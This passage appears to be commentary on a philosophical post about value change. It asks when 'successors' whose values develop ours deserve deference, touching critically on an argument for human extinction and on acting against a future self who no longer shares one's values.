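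The successors the post recommends need not agree with us about everything. They may have thought much further than we have, and see us as bumbling along in the right direction. If their values are developments of ours, we should let them use their better judgement, and even make sacrifices to leave them a suitable planet. But it is hard to tell whether a value is a development of ours. Abolishing slavery developed a concern for people that many slave owners already had for their own families. Someone could also describe the human extinction Shiller argues for as a development of our concern for future generations, though plenty of people who share that concern would be appalled. The post's standard is what we would want if we could think it out well enough, and nobody can check that just by asking people what they want now.

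The post applies the same reasoning to your own future. It advises working against the interests of a later person who is biologically continuous with you but keeps none of your point of view and pursues nothing that matters to you. A woman who accepted this might spend a century studying how to live for a million years, learn that she would become such a person, and leave her money to someone other than her future self.
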